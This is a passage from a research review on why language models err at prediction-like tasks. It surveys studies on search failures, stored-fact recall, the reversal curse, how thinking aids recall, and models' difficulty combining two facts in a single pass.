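| Found a related source with different details | 32.7% |
| Answer in an unusable format | 9.2% |
| Overrode the evidence with the model's own assumptions | 8.2% |
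| Misread the right source | 3.3% |
| Other (wrong person or place, wrong date, lost qualifier) | 7.8% |

The first two causes account for 71.5% of the errors. In one case, a BBC article in Hindi reported that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant sailors. The chatbots found English pages that gave 10–12% and answered with that figure. Turning search off on questions about US and Canadian news lowered accuracy by 31 to 46 points.

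The percentages are approximate, since all three models agreed on only 55% of the errors. We also can't attribute all the search failures to the search engine, because the chatbot writes the queries and chooses which source to rely on. More importantly, the questions are retrieval tasks that ask for details a news article states outright. They require almost no inference, so most errors were bound to come from search. The errors are therefore weak evidence about why models fail at prediction.

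Good search was no longer enough when Suzgun and colleagues inserted a false detail into each question, such as the wrong source for a statistic. The accuracy of four chatbots fell from 88–96% to 19–70%. Claude 4.5 Sonnet noticed 78% of the false details but got only 46% of the questions right.

### Which models gain from extra facts?

Small models tend to gain the most from extra facts. Radha, Meyerhofer and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications*, tested this on 250 expert-written questions about inertial confinement fusion, which uses lasers or other drivers to compress fuel until it fuses. Three language models graded the answers on a scale of 0 to 100. When Google's small open model Gemma 4 could draw on the research literature, its score rose from 34.7 to 48.5 with one search system and 49.4 with another. GPT-5.4's score rose from 63.2 to 63.9 and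 64.5, and neither change was statistically significant.

The simplest explanation is that GPT-5.4 had already learned most of what it could find in the literature. Its scores fit this explanation: it got 68 when it had to give the relevant equation and 55 on numerical calculations, which suggests that it often recalled the right physics but made mistakes in applying it. Still, this test is weaker than one that supplies the exact facts, because the search may have missed what GPT-5.4 needed.

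*DocScope* (2026) supplied the exact facts for questions about long documents. Giving models only the right pages raised accuracy by 11.6 points for Qwen3-VL-235B, an open model, and by 4.1 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6. All four models tested gained most from the last step, which gave them the relevant facts already extracted from the page. Claude then got 92.0% right, while the much smaller Ministral 3 8B got 78.6%. Since both models had the same facts, the remaining 13-point difference comes mainly from how well they use them.

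The main bottleneck therefore depends on both the model and the task. On specialist science questions, small models such as Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 4 fail first because they lack or don't recall the facts, and then because they reason poorly. When strong models look up recent news or facts scattered over several sources, they fail mostly at search. They still make many errors on derivations, and on questions about how one change affects everything that depends on it, even when the facts are supplied. More background reading doesn't reliably improve prediction. In CUSP's search experiment, for instance, access to earlier research didn't improve GPT-5.4's choice of mechanisms.

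As models improve, reasoning failures may account for a larger share of their errors. Between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, retrieval loss on DeR2 fell by almost half, from 24.4 points to 12.7, while the shortfall with the concepts supplied fell only from 18.6 to 16.2. One pair of models is weak evidence, and Gemini 3 Pro's retrieval loss was no better than its predecessor's. None of these tests includes the GPT-6 models, so it isn't known whether the trend has continued.

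## Can models recall the facts they have stored?

Models can't reliably recall the facts they have stored. In a large test, the best models of late 2025 had stored nearly all of the Wikipedia facts tested. But when they answered without thinking, they got at least one of four simple questions wrong for a quarter to a third of the facts. Thinking fixed about half of these failures.

Models predict from facts they recall, so weak recall can look like weak reasoning, as in the earlier example of the enzyme that clears drug A.

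### How WikiProfile separates encoding from recall

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) compares a missing fact to an empty shelf and a stored fact that the model can't reach to a lost key. Ordinary accuracy scores count both as errors. The paper's benchmark, WikiProfile, distinguishes them using ten questions about each of 2,150 facts.

One of their examples is that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. The ten questions about a fact like this fall into three groups:

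- Two encoding tasks show the model the Wikipedia text up to the point where it names the Boardwalk. One asks the model to continue the sentence, and the other asks where Oasis played its first gig.
- Four knowledge questions come without the passage. Two ask where Oasis first played, in different words. The other two are reversed and ask which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk.
- Four more questions are multiple-choice versions of the knowledge questions.

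Each model answered every question eight times and passed a question if more than half of its gradable answers were right. It counted as having encoded a fact if it passed either encoding task without thinking, and as knowing the fact only if it passed all four knowledge questions.

The first rule is lenient because Calderon and colleagues chose facts that are hard to guess from the passage, so passing once is good evidence that the model has stored the fact. Another reason is that a model can fail the completion task by continuing the sentence in a different but sensible way. The second rule is strict because a model that can answer in only one wording or direction can't use the fact reliably. Thinking is off in the encoding tasks so that the model can't work out an answer it hasn't stored.

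Combining the two rules, with and without thinking, gives five profiles:

- **Direct recall:** the model has encoded the fact and knows it without thinking.
- **Recall with thinking:** it has encoded the fact but knows it only with thinking.
- **Recall failure:** it has encoded the fact but doesn't know it even with thinking.
- **Encoding failure:** it has neither encoded the fact nor knows it.
- **Inference without encoding:** it hasn't encoded the fact but gets it right with thinking, perhaps by working it out from other facts.

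### Most errors in strong models are recall failures

Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models. The table shows the percentage of facts in each profile for six of them.

| Model | Direct recall | Recall with thinking | Recall failure | Encoding failure | Inference without encoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 | 4.0 | 0.8 |
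| GPT-5.2 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 17.6 | 6.8 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.7 | 10.3 | 19.6 | 4.1 | 0.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 | 23.1 | 0.5 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 | 85.2 | 0.5 |

Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 98% of the facts and GPT-5 had encoded 95%. Without thinking, Gemini failed to recall 25.8% of the facts despite having encoded them, and GPT-5 failed to recall 33.7%. With thinking, Gemini recalled 58% of the encoded facts it had missed and GPT-5 recalled 64%. Across all the models trained to think before answering, the range was 40–65%.

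A model that got each question right 92% of the time, independently, would pass all four for only 72% of the facts. So Gemini's result doesn't mean that someone who asks it a single question will get a wrong answer a quarter of the time. GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 83% of the facts it had encoded, and both reversed questions for 74%.

The 17% of encoded facts that GPT-5 missed on direct questions is the clearest measure of failed recall, because the encoding tasks and the direct questions have the same answer. The figure may be a little too high, since the encoding passages have a median length of 100 words and could contain clues that help a model guess facts it hasn't stored. Running the encoding tasks on events after a model's knowledge cutoff would show how often it can guess correctly from the passage.

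Size probably helps recall a great deal, although Calderon and colleagues also conclude that larger models store more but don't necessarily recall better. In the Gemma 3 family, direct recall of encoded facts rose from 6% in the 1B model to 47% in the 27B model, even though the larger model had encoded more obscure facts, which should be harder to recall. Recall failures make up a larger share of all facts in the 27B model, but that is because the 1B model had encoded too few facts to fail on many.

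None of the 13 models came out in 2026, so the test doesn't show how well current models recall what they have stored.

### Rare facts

Models recall facts from obscure Wikipedia pages less well than facts from popular ones. Calderon and colleagues compared the least-viewed fifth of pages with the most-viewed fifth. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the facts from the obscure pages and 99.5% from the popular pages. It directly recalled 63% of the encoded facts from the obscure pages and 85% from the popular pages.

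They take this as evidence that rare facts are mainly a recall problem, and the conclusion holds for Gemini. On the obscure pages, it had failed to encode 5.5% of the facts and had encoded but couldn't directly recall another 35%. Popularity still had a larger relative effect on encoding than on recall. Gemini was 11 times as likely not to have encoded an obscure fact as a popular one, but only 2.4 times as likely to fail to recall one it had encoded.

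Thinking helped most where recall was weakest. It raised Gemini's recall by 20 points on the obscure facts and 11 on the popular ones.

### The reversal curse

Models recall a fact poorly when a question reverses the order in which they learned it. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3 on invented facts such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". The model gave the right name 96.7% of the time for questions like "Who composed *Abyssal Melodies*?", but its accuracy was 0.1% when the question gave the name and asked for the description.

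GPT-4 also had trouble reversing facts about real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time. When Berglund and colleagues gave it the parents it had named and asked for the child, it answered correctly only 33% of the time, even with ten attempts per question. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but couldn't name her son when given only her name. Models could reverse a fact when it was in the prompt, so the failure isn't one of logic.

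The effect is much smaller in WikiProfile. GPT-5's recall was 9 points lower on reversed questions than on direct ones, and only 2 points lower with thinking. Many Wikipedia facts probably appear in both orders in the training data, unlike the invented facts.

On the multiple-choice versions, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the 13 models, and were easier for nine. Calderon and colleagues infer that the models have learned the link in both directions and that the reversal curse is a recall problem.

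This inference is weaker than it looks, because a model can answer a reversed multiple-choice question by recalling the fact in the forward direction. Given four bands, it can check each one for a link to the Boardwalk, without having to recall Oasis from the Boardwalk. The encoding tasks also test only the forward direction, so a fact can count as encoded even if the model has stored nothing that leads from the club to the band.

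Experiments on small models suggest that language models store the two directions of a fact separately. Models normally learn by predicting the next word, so a sentence that runs from A to B trains them to predict B from A but never A from B. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) changed the training so that the model sometimes had to fill in a hidden A. On invented celebrities, this raised the reversed accuracy of Gemma 3 4B from near zero to 45%. When they hid other parts of the sentence but never A, accuracy stayed at zero.

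Coda-Forno and colleagues then compared the model's internal activity for each fact and its reverse. The two were far apart, and a simple classifier could not distinguish a fact paired with its own reverse from a fact paired with an unrelated one. They conclude that the model had probably learned the reverse as a second entry rather than learning a general way to reverse facts. Their classifier could only detect linear patterns, so the two entries may still be linked in a more complex way.

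Other studies point to word order in the training data. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) reports that models trained on both orders answered forward and reversed questions almost equally well. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* that more data alone doesn't solve the problem, because most facts are rare even in trillions of words of text. But in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) raised a one-billion-parameter model's success rate on reversed questions from near zero to 50% by modifying the training set.

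A failure on a reversed question may therefore be partly an encoding failure, even when WikiProfile counts it as a recall failure.

### Recognizing answers that models can't produce

Models are often better at checking a fact than at producing it. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) asked GPT-5.4 for the scores of NBA games from around 2013, and the model gave the right score 50% of the time. When given a score to check, it accepted the correct one 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time.

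The average of 80% and 88% is 84%, which is 34 points above 50%. Correcting for chance lowers the 84% to 68%, which narrows the gap to about 18 points. Some of the remaining gap may reflect partial knowledge. For instance, a model that remembers only which team won can still reject a score that has the other team winning.

Davidson and colleagues taught eight open models 150 invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, to see how the gap arises. The models learned to verify the facts before they could produce them. When training continued on unrelated facts, their ability to produce the original ones collapsed, while their ability to verify them declined more slowly.

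Verification was less reliable when facts changed. After training on a new answer to an old question, the models produced the new answer but accepted both the old and new answers as correct. Similarly, the frontier models were more likely to accept the wrong song for a position on the Billboard Hot 100 music chart if that song had held the position a week earlier or later.

A model usually has to produce the relevant facts unprompted to make a prediction, but a multiple-choice retrieval test only requires it to recognize them. This difference could explain part of the gap between scores on multiple-choice retrieval tests and free-response prediction tests.

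### Why thinking helps models recall facts

A question such as where Oasis first played has no steps to work through, so it's not obvious why thinking should help. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) studied this in Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, which can all answer with thinking on or off. All three models did better with thinking on when tested on two sets of 1,000 factual questions, SimpleQA-Verified and EntityQuestions. The advantage was often larger when they had up to 100 attempts at each question, so thinking seems to help the models reach answers they would otherwise almost never produce.

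Gekhman and colleagues propose two explanations. The first is that generating text gives the model more computation before it answers, whatever the text contains. To test this, they replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. The model was still more accurate than with thinking off, scoring 26.2% rather than 20.6% on SimpleQA-Verified and 55.4% rather than 45.7% on EntityQuestions.

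Repeating the filler sentence helped more than writing it once, so the amount of computation seems to matter. Part of the benefit may still come from the model working better in thinking mode, for example because it had more training in that mode. On SimpleQA-Verified, the benefit of adding filler peaked at about 2,000 tokens and then declined.

One question was when the chemist Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. Without thinking, the model answered 2019. With thinking, it correctly answered 2018, although it only restated the question and planned a web search it couldn't run. It also answered 2018 with the repeated filler, but not with a single filler sentence.

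The second explanation is that related facts in the model's thinking help it recall the answer. Gekhman and colleagues call this factual priming. They extracted the facts from the model's thinking, removed statements that gave the answer, and put the rest in the prompt with thinking turned off. The model did better with these facts than with meaningless text of similar length.

In one example, a model answering without thinking gave the wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal. When the prompt listed the first nine kings, which the model had recalled during thinking, it correctly named Birendra. When the prompt contained filler of the same length instead, the model named the seventh king.

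The evidence for priming doesn't rule out that the model sometimes recognizes the answer instead of recalling it. Gekhman and colleagues removed only statements that explicitly linked the answer to the question, so the answer's name could remain elsewhere in the list. Removing every mention of the name would test this possibility, but it would also remove some legitimate related facts.

For a single attempt, extra computation may account for most of the benefit of thinking. In a separate analysis, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 27.9% on SimpleQA-Verified and 56.9% on EntityQuestions with normal thinking, compared with 26.2% and 55.4% with filler. The content of the thinking seems to matter more over many attempts, where filler never matched normal thinking.

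Models answer incorrectly more often when their thinking text contains false facts. On EntityQuestions, the model was right 71% of the time when all the facts in its thinking were correct and 32% when at least one was false. Much of this difference arises because hard questions produce both more false facts and more wrong answers. A smaller difference remained when Gekhman and colleagues compared attempts at the same question.

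### Does thinking recall the answer or work it out?

WikiProfile is another way to test whether thinking helps models recall facts or infer them. If models mainly used thinking to infer answers from other facts, thinking should also help with facts they hadn't encoded. In the models trained to think, thinking recovered 40–65% of the encoded facts they couldn't directly recall, but less than 20% of the facts they hadn't encoded. The comparison is imperfect because a model that lacks one fact about an obscure subject probably also lacks the related facts it would need to infer it.

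Calderon and colleagues found that models trained to think became more consistently correct across the eight attempts when they did so. This rules out the lucky-guess explanation for these models, in which thinking helps only by making answers more varied, so that one is more likely to be right by chance. When they only prompted Gemma 3 models to reason step by step, the models got at least one answer right more often but became less consistent. The recall benefit may therefore depend on training.

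More thinking doesn't always improve recall. Davidson and colleagues found that raising the reasoning effort of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 models made little difference to how often the models produced correct basketball scores, share prices or lottery numbers. The study compared levels of effort, so a small amount of thinking may already have provided most of the benefit. Isolated numbers also have few related facts that could prime their recall.

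### Practice with one set of facts can improve recall of another

A model may also fail to recall a fact because it hasn't learned to respond to the form of the request. In October 2026, Jang, Kim and Lee tested this in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* by training small models in two stages. One copy of a model was first trained on invented capitals written only as statements, such as "The capital of A is B." Another copy was trained on the same capitals written in five forms, including a question and an instruction. Both copies then learned 1,000 new capitals, all written as statements.

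Because the second stage was identical for both copies, any difference in how well they recalled the new capitals must come from the first stage. The table shows how often each copy of Pythia-410M, the main model, produced the right capital.

| Request | Practice with statements only | Practice with five forms |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of X is | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| - Capital of X: | 0.0% | 97.7% |
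| The capital of X: | 2.4% | 99.3% |
| X capital: | 0.0% | 22.7% |
| X's capital is | 3.9% | 16.5% |
| The city that is the capital of X is | 89.5% | 80.1% |

The rise from 0 to 97.7% shows that a model can store a fact almost perfectly and still be unable to produce it in another form. The statement-only copy still scored zero on the other form after training four times as long on the new capitals. The missing skill had little to do with particular facts, since practice on capitals paired with the wrong countries raised the score to 64%, and practice on currencies raised it to 90%.

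However, the untrained form, "- Capital of X:", differs only by a dash from "Capital of X:", one of the five practice forms. The model improved much less on requests that shared less wording with the practice forms, and it got slightly worse on one of those requests. Practice seems to have taught it to respond to particular phrases near the answer more than to handle requests in general.

Jang and colleagues traced the failure to the model's internal state just before it answers. When they replaced the state produced by the failing request with the one from "The capital of X is", accuracy rose from 0 to 96%. The reverse swap cut accuracy on the statement from nearly 100% to 2%. A state taken from a question about a different country worked almost as well, so the state must carry information about how to answer, not just the answer.

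Large chat models have probably had enough practice with ordinary questions to avoid this problem. Calderon and colleagues found no significant difference between their two wordings of each question in any of the 13 models. In Jang and colleagues' experiment, even the small Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 60% on the dash form without the extra practice. For stronger models, a question's wording seems to matter less than its direction and the rarity of the fact.

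### Recall failures can look like reasoning failures

Suppose a doctor asks which of a patient's ten medicines will build up if the patient starts a drug that blocks CYP3A4. Reference texts usually name the medicine first and then the enzyme that breaks it down. The model may have to go from the enzyme to the medicines, and recall is weaker in that direction. If it misses simvastatin, the error looks like poor reasoning about drug interactions, even though the model may know what happens when an enzyme is blocked.

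Researchers can tell the difference by asking for each fact separately, without hints, in the direction that the problem requires. Asking whether CYP3A4 breaks down simvastatin is not enough, because a model that can confirm this may still fail to recall simvastatin when the question doesn't name it. The KRUX experiments described earlier have the same limitation, since the small Qwen model could answer most of the factual questions but may not have recalled those facts while solving the problems.

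Thinking also makes recall failures harder to separate from reasoning failures. If a model's score rises when it thinks, it may have reasoned better or just recalled more. Gekhman and colleagues found no evidence that thinking helped more on SimpleQA-Verified questions labeled as needing reasoning or several steps than on simple ones, although few questions had those labels. A benchmark such as SciReas-Pro, which selects questions that models get right only with more thinking, may therefore include some that are difficult mainly because the facts are hard to recall.

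Poor recall probably accounts for some of the gap on tests that require models to answer from memory. But it can't explain the errors models make when the facts are in the prompt, as in DeR2 and RECON.

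## Why can a model hold two facts and fail to combine them?

A model that must answer immediately often can't combine two facts, even when it can recall each separately. It has to find the first answer partway through its layers and then look up the second fact in the layers that remain. Reasoning in writing before answering removes most of this problem, because the model can write down the first answer and then use all its layers to look up the second fact.

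### What has to happen in one pass

To answer "Where was the singer of 'Rolling in the Deep' born?", a model must first identify the singer as Adele and then recall that Adele was born in London. The question doesn't mention Adele, so the model has to come up with the name internally.

Almost all language models are transformers, which process text through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer combines information from the tokens so far, adds information stored in its weights, and sends the result to the next layer. One trip through the stack, called a pass, produces one token of output.

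A model that answers without writing out intermediate steps must do both lookups in order during a single pass through its layers. Suppose it has 32 layers and identifies Adele at layer 16. Only layers 17 to 32 can then look up her birthplace. If the weights that link Adele to London are in layer 10, the model can't use them for this lookup because that layer has already run.

If the model can write out intermediate steps before answering, it can write "Adele" first. The name then becomes part of the input and passes through every layer, starting with the first, so the second step only requires recalling one fact.

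### The compositionality gap

Press and colleagues named this failure the compositionality gap in 2022. They measured it as the share of two-step questions a model gets wrong among those where it can answer both steps separately. If a model can answer both steps for 80 songs but gives the right birthplace directly for only 48 of them, the gap is 32/80, or 40%. Press and colleagues tested the GPT-3 models with questions about celebrities and encyclopedic facts and found a persistent gap.

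In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) repeated the test on newer models with 18 tasks, such as finding the birth year of a book's author. Each prompt gave ten example inputs with their final answers, then a new input. Llama 3 3B, a small model, failed on 20–100% of the questions whose individual steps it could answer, depending on the task. The table shows the gap for other models on four of the tasks, with 100 questions per task.

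| Model | Compositionality gap |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 1B | 72% |
| Llama 3 405B | 39% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (thinks first) | 31% |
| GPT-4o | 49% |
| o4-mini (thinks first) | 18% |

Increasing model size narrowed the gap less and less, and the gap didn't shrink at all between the 70B and 405B versions of Llama 3. Reasoning models had smaller gaps than non-reasoning models of the same generation, although o4-mini and GPT-4o differ in other ways too.

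The remaining 18% for o4-mini may overstate its trouble combining facts. One of the four tasks asks for the Spanish translation of an English word's opposite. This can have several reasonable answers, but only an exact match counted as correct.

### Shortcuts can hide the failure

A right answer doesn't prove that the model took both steps. If its training text often mentions "Rolling in the Deep" and London together, it can go straight from the song to the city. Khandelwal and Pavlick looked for the answer to the first step in Llama 3 3B's internal activity on questions it got right. When the model translated a word's opposite into Spanish, the English opposite showed up clearly in the middle layers, but when it gave the birth year of a film's director, they found no trace of the director.

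In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2025) prevented shortcuts by excluding questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training text. One of their examples asks which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The best models combined the facts 80% of the time when the linking answer was a country, but only 5% of the time when it was a year, as in the Olympics question. They did far better when they could write out the steps. A single score for two-step reasoning therefore depends heavily on which kinds of fact the test links.

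Invented facts rule out shortcuts because no document can contain the combined answer. Balesni and colleagues trained models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on such facts (*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, 2024). The models failed to combine two invented facts but could combine an invented fact with a real one. Biran and colleagues (2024) also reported that models often fail to combine facts they have stored correctly.

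Tests with invented facts probably understate what models can do with ordinary knowledge, because real facts appear in many training documents and wordings. The experiments on invented capitals described earlier showed how much the form of training matters.

### Newer models can combine more facts without thinking

The best models of late 2025 could often answer two-step questions without writing out their reasoning. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, built questions from real facts that are unlikely to appear together. For example, to name the winner of the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year equal to 1900 plus the atomic number of rubidium, a model has to recall that the number is 37 and then recall the winner for 1937. Always guessing the most common answer would be right less than 5% of the time.

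Some runs added filler after the question, which consisted of the numbers from 1 to 300.

| Model, answering without thinking | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4 with filler | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro with filler | 60% | 34% |

The Gemini scores are less certain because nobody can fully switch off that model's thinking. Greenblatt used a workaround and counted any answer that came with reasoning as wrong. Greenblatt estimated a little under a 10% chance that hidden reasoning had greatly inflated the scores.

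Missing knowledge can't explain the errors. Claude Opus 4.5 got 99.7% of the single steps right, so if errors were independent, it should have gotten about 0.997² = 99.4% of the two-step questions right. With thinking, it got 96.8% of all the questions right, including those with three and four steps. Without thinking, it did worse than Opus 4.

Another of Greenblatt's tests shows that the difficulty is in taking steps one after another. Opus 4.5 could add two recalled numbers, such as an atomic number and somebody's age at death, 85.7% of the time. When the question asked instead for the element whose atomic number equals such a sum, its score fell to 7.3%. Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 89% to 36%. We would expect these drops if models run out of usable layers, because a model can look up two numbers in the same layers but can't start looking up the element until it has the sum.

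Depth is probably not the only limit, because filler also helps. Its text is fixed in advance, so it can't carry the linking answer back to the first layer as thinking does. It only gives the model more room to compute in parallel.

Models have improved further in 2026. *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* reports that Astra is much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at answering multi-hop questions without thinking, though it still does badly on some. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould, Woodruff and colleagues found that the length of task models can complete without thinking has doubled roughly every year.

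### Why the second lookup fails

The clearest evidence on the cause comes from small models whose training data the experimenters controlled completely. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained an eight-layer transformer on an artificial world of entities and relations. The training data included every fact, but its two-step questions used only some of them.

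The model learned all the single facts, but its success on new two-step questions depended on how the second fact had appeared in training. If that fact had served as a second step, the model eventually combined it with new first facts, including some it had seen only on their own. If the second fact had appeared only on its own, accuracy stayed near chance however long training continued.

In the earlier example, the model finds Adele but can't use her birthplace unless its training included using that fact as a second step. Zhang and colleagues traced this to what different layers do. When the model answers a one-step question, the lower layers find the answer by about layer 5, and the upper layers only convert it into output. The upper layers therefore never learn to look up the fact themselves, which they must do to answer a two-step question.

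Two changes to the model support this account. In the first, researchers trained only the upper layers to look up the missing facts from internal signals, without using any two-step questions. Accuracy rose substantially on the questions the model had failed. In the second, they made the top four layers share weights with the bottom four and ran the signal through them twice. This "looped" model can reach the same stored facts on both passes, and it learned to answer all the types of two-step question.

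Looping isn't always enough. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) tested models on questions whose linking entity never appeared in any two-step training example. A standard transformer and a looped one both answered almost none of these questions correctly. This test was harder than the earlier experiment, where only particular facts were missing from the two-step examples and the model could have trained on other questions with the same linking entity.

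Zhang and Chen then built a looped model that passes the linking entity to the second loop as an ordinary input token, much as if the model had written the name down. Two of its three versions answered the questions almost perfectly when they were trained to predict only the answer. But language models normally learn to predict every token, and under that kind of training accuracy rose and then declined. During the decline, the model could still recall both facts but failed at the second step. So even when a design makes two-step reasoning possible, ordinary training may not teach or preserve it.

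### What the training data teaches

These results point to a broader explanation, that models learn facts and procedures from different kinds of text. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis et al., 2024) estimated which training documents most influenced a model's answers. These documents often contained the answer to factual questions. For reasoning questions, which were simple mathematical problems, they tended to show how to solve that kind of problem.

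If this holds more generally, training a model on more text about Adele will improve its recall but won't teach it to combine facts. To learn that, it needs text that shows facts being combined. The evidence is indirect because Ruis and colleagues estimated the influence of documents instead of retraining the models without them. Their math problems also involve written steps, which makes them quite different from recalling two facts in a single pass.

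Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained language models on controlled data to study how they use stored knowledge. The models could recall facts flexibly but struggled with even the simplest operations on them, such as classifying or comparing, unless they first wrote the facts down. For example, a model that can recall a person's birth year may still be unable to determine whether it is even without first writing out the year.

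Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, Part 4.2, shows that the trouble isn't limited to stored facts. This study trained 64 models from scratch, with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, on at least a trillion tokens of web text each. The tests put all the facts in the prompt:

- **One step:** five sentences each give a person's year of birth, and the question asks for one of those years. Every type of model scored at least 99%.
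- **Two steps:** three sentences give years of birth, and three more say that another person was born in the same year as one of the first three. The question asks for the year of one of these other people. Guessing among the three years would be right 33% of the time, and nearly every model scored within five points of that.

The 8B transformers did somewhat better on the two-step test, answering about 50% of the questions correctly, or about a quarter after correcting for chance. Most of their advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text separated the sentences.

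These models were only pretrained on web text, and they had to answer immediately. Opus 4.5, a much stronger model, didn't show the same weakness. When Greenblatt gave it tables containing the facts for each step and repeated the problem several times, it answered two-step and three-step questions perfectly without writing out any reasoning first.

Allen-Zhu recommends including simple two-step examples early in training, so that models prepare for reasoning while they learn facts. The study didn't test this on its large models, but in an earlier experiment, a transformer with fewer than 100 million parameters quickly became almost perfect at a multi-step retrieval task when its training data included examples of it. This is good evidence that a lack of suitable examples limited the larger models more than their size did.

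### Do facts and reasoning occupy different layers?

Some researchers propose that lower layers hold knowledge and higher layers do the reasoning. This would fit the idea that the second lookup comes too late, but most of the evidence for such a split is correlational.

*Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (Yang, Gao and Wu, 2025; published at the AAAI conference in March 2026) compared fast answers, where models had to output a single letter with no explanation, with slow answers, where they had to think at length first. In the two models whose layers were compared, Qwen 7B and Llama 8B, the lower layers behaved similarly in both modes, but the higher layers behaved differently. Yang, Gao and Wu conclude that knowledge retrieval happens mainly in the lower layers and reasoning in the higher ones.

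This conclusion goes beyond the evidence. The higher layers prepare the next token, which is a letter in one mode and the start of a long explanation in the other, so we would expect them to differ between modes even if no reasoning took place there. The study also treats fast answers as pure retrieval, but Greenblatt's results show that a model can take two or three steps in a fast answer. And the experiments on thinking in the previous section showed that answering slowly can improve recall as well as reasoning.

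The accuracy scores in the same study are more useful. Thinking raised the average score of 15 models by 19 points in mathematics and 11.5 in physics, but lowered it by 1.4 in history and 3 in political science. Thinking only helps a model combine facts if the model is good enough at thinking, and the smallest models gained little or nothing overall because they often changed correct answers to wrong ones. Llama 1B did this with 53% of its correct fast answers, compared with 7% for Llama 70B.

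Wang and colleagues, who treat the difference between retrieval and reasoning as a matter of degree, trained a simple classifier on each layer's activity to pick out the correct option before the model had produced an answer. On two fact-heavy benchmarks, the classifier did increasingly well from the middle layers upward. On two reasoning benchmarks, LogiQA and MathQA, it stayed close to the baseline for Llama and OLMo models. For a Qwen model, it beat the baseline by 18 points on LogiQA and 11 on MathQA, compared with 69 on SciQ, a set of science questions.

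This pattern fits the single-pass account, since the model often doesn't yet have the answer to a reasoning question when it starts to write. It doesn't fit a simple division that places facts in the lower layers, because the answers to factual questions became readable in the middle and upper layers. However, a fact could be stored in a lower layer and only become readable in a higher one.

Wang and colleagues claim only associations, and one of their checks shows why. Lower-layer activity at first seemed to differ a good deal between benchmarks, but much of that difference came from how the questions ended. When they added "Answer:" to the end of every question, the differences shrank and the order of the benchmarks changed considerably.

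Bick, Xing and Gu (2025), in *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, switched off single attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens, to see whether they mattered. They used a version of Llama-3.1-8B with its later layers removed. Switching off one head in the 17th or 18th layer cut the model's score on MMLU, a four-option exam benchmark, from 66% to about 25%, the score expected from guessing. Its score on a group of other knowledge tests stayed at 39%.

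The head helped the model match the right answer to its letter, which MMLU requires and the other tests don't. It evidently didn't store the facts or do the reasoning. Researchers who only observed high activity in the head during hard exam questions could easily have mistaken it for a center of reasoning.

The interventions by Zhang and colleagues are stronger evidence that the order of layers matters, but they were done on an eight-layer model in an artificial world, and large models may work differently. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) questions whether large models take the steps in layer order, and Khandelwal and Pavlick's film-director examples show that a model can sometimes answer correctly with no visible trace of a first step.

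### Quick answers and long deliberation

The limit on a single pass explains a good part of the gap on tests where models must answer immediately. It would explain, for instance, why DeepSeek-V3.1 applied Lipinski's rule of five much less reliably than DeepSeek-R1, which generates reasoning before answering. The rule requires checking several properties of a molecule against thresholds, which is a lot to do in one pass.

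It explains much less about forecasts, because the systems that compete on Metaculus or in FutureSim can write thousands of tokens before they commit to a probability. If a model has written down that a minister has lost the prime minister's support, it doesn't need to hold that fact in its middle layers while it looks up how often such ministers resign.

Two-step questions are also easier than most predictions because they specify which facts to combine. The wording of "Where was the singer of this song born?" gives both steps, finding the singer and then the birthplace. A question about how drug B affects the level of drug A doesn't mention the enzyme that connects them, so the model has to infer that an enzyme might be involved. Thinking before answering gives the model a chance to make that inference but doesn't specify which connection to look for. On DeR2, models left out needed concepts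 even when the prompt listed them.

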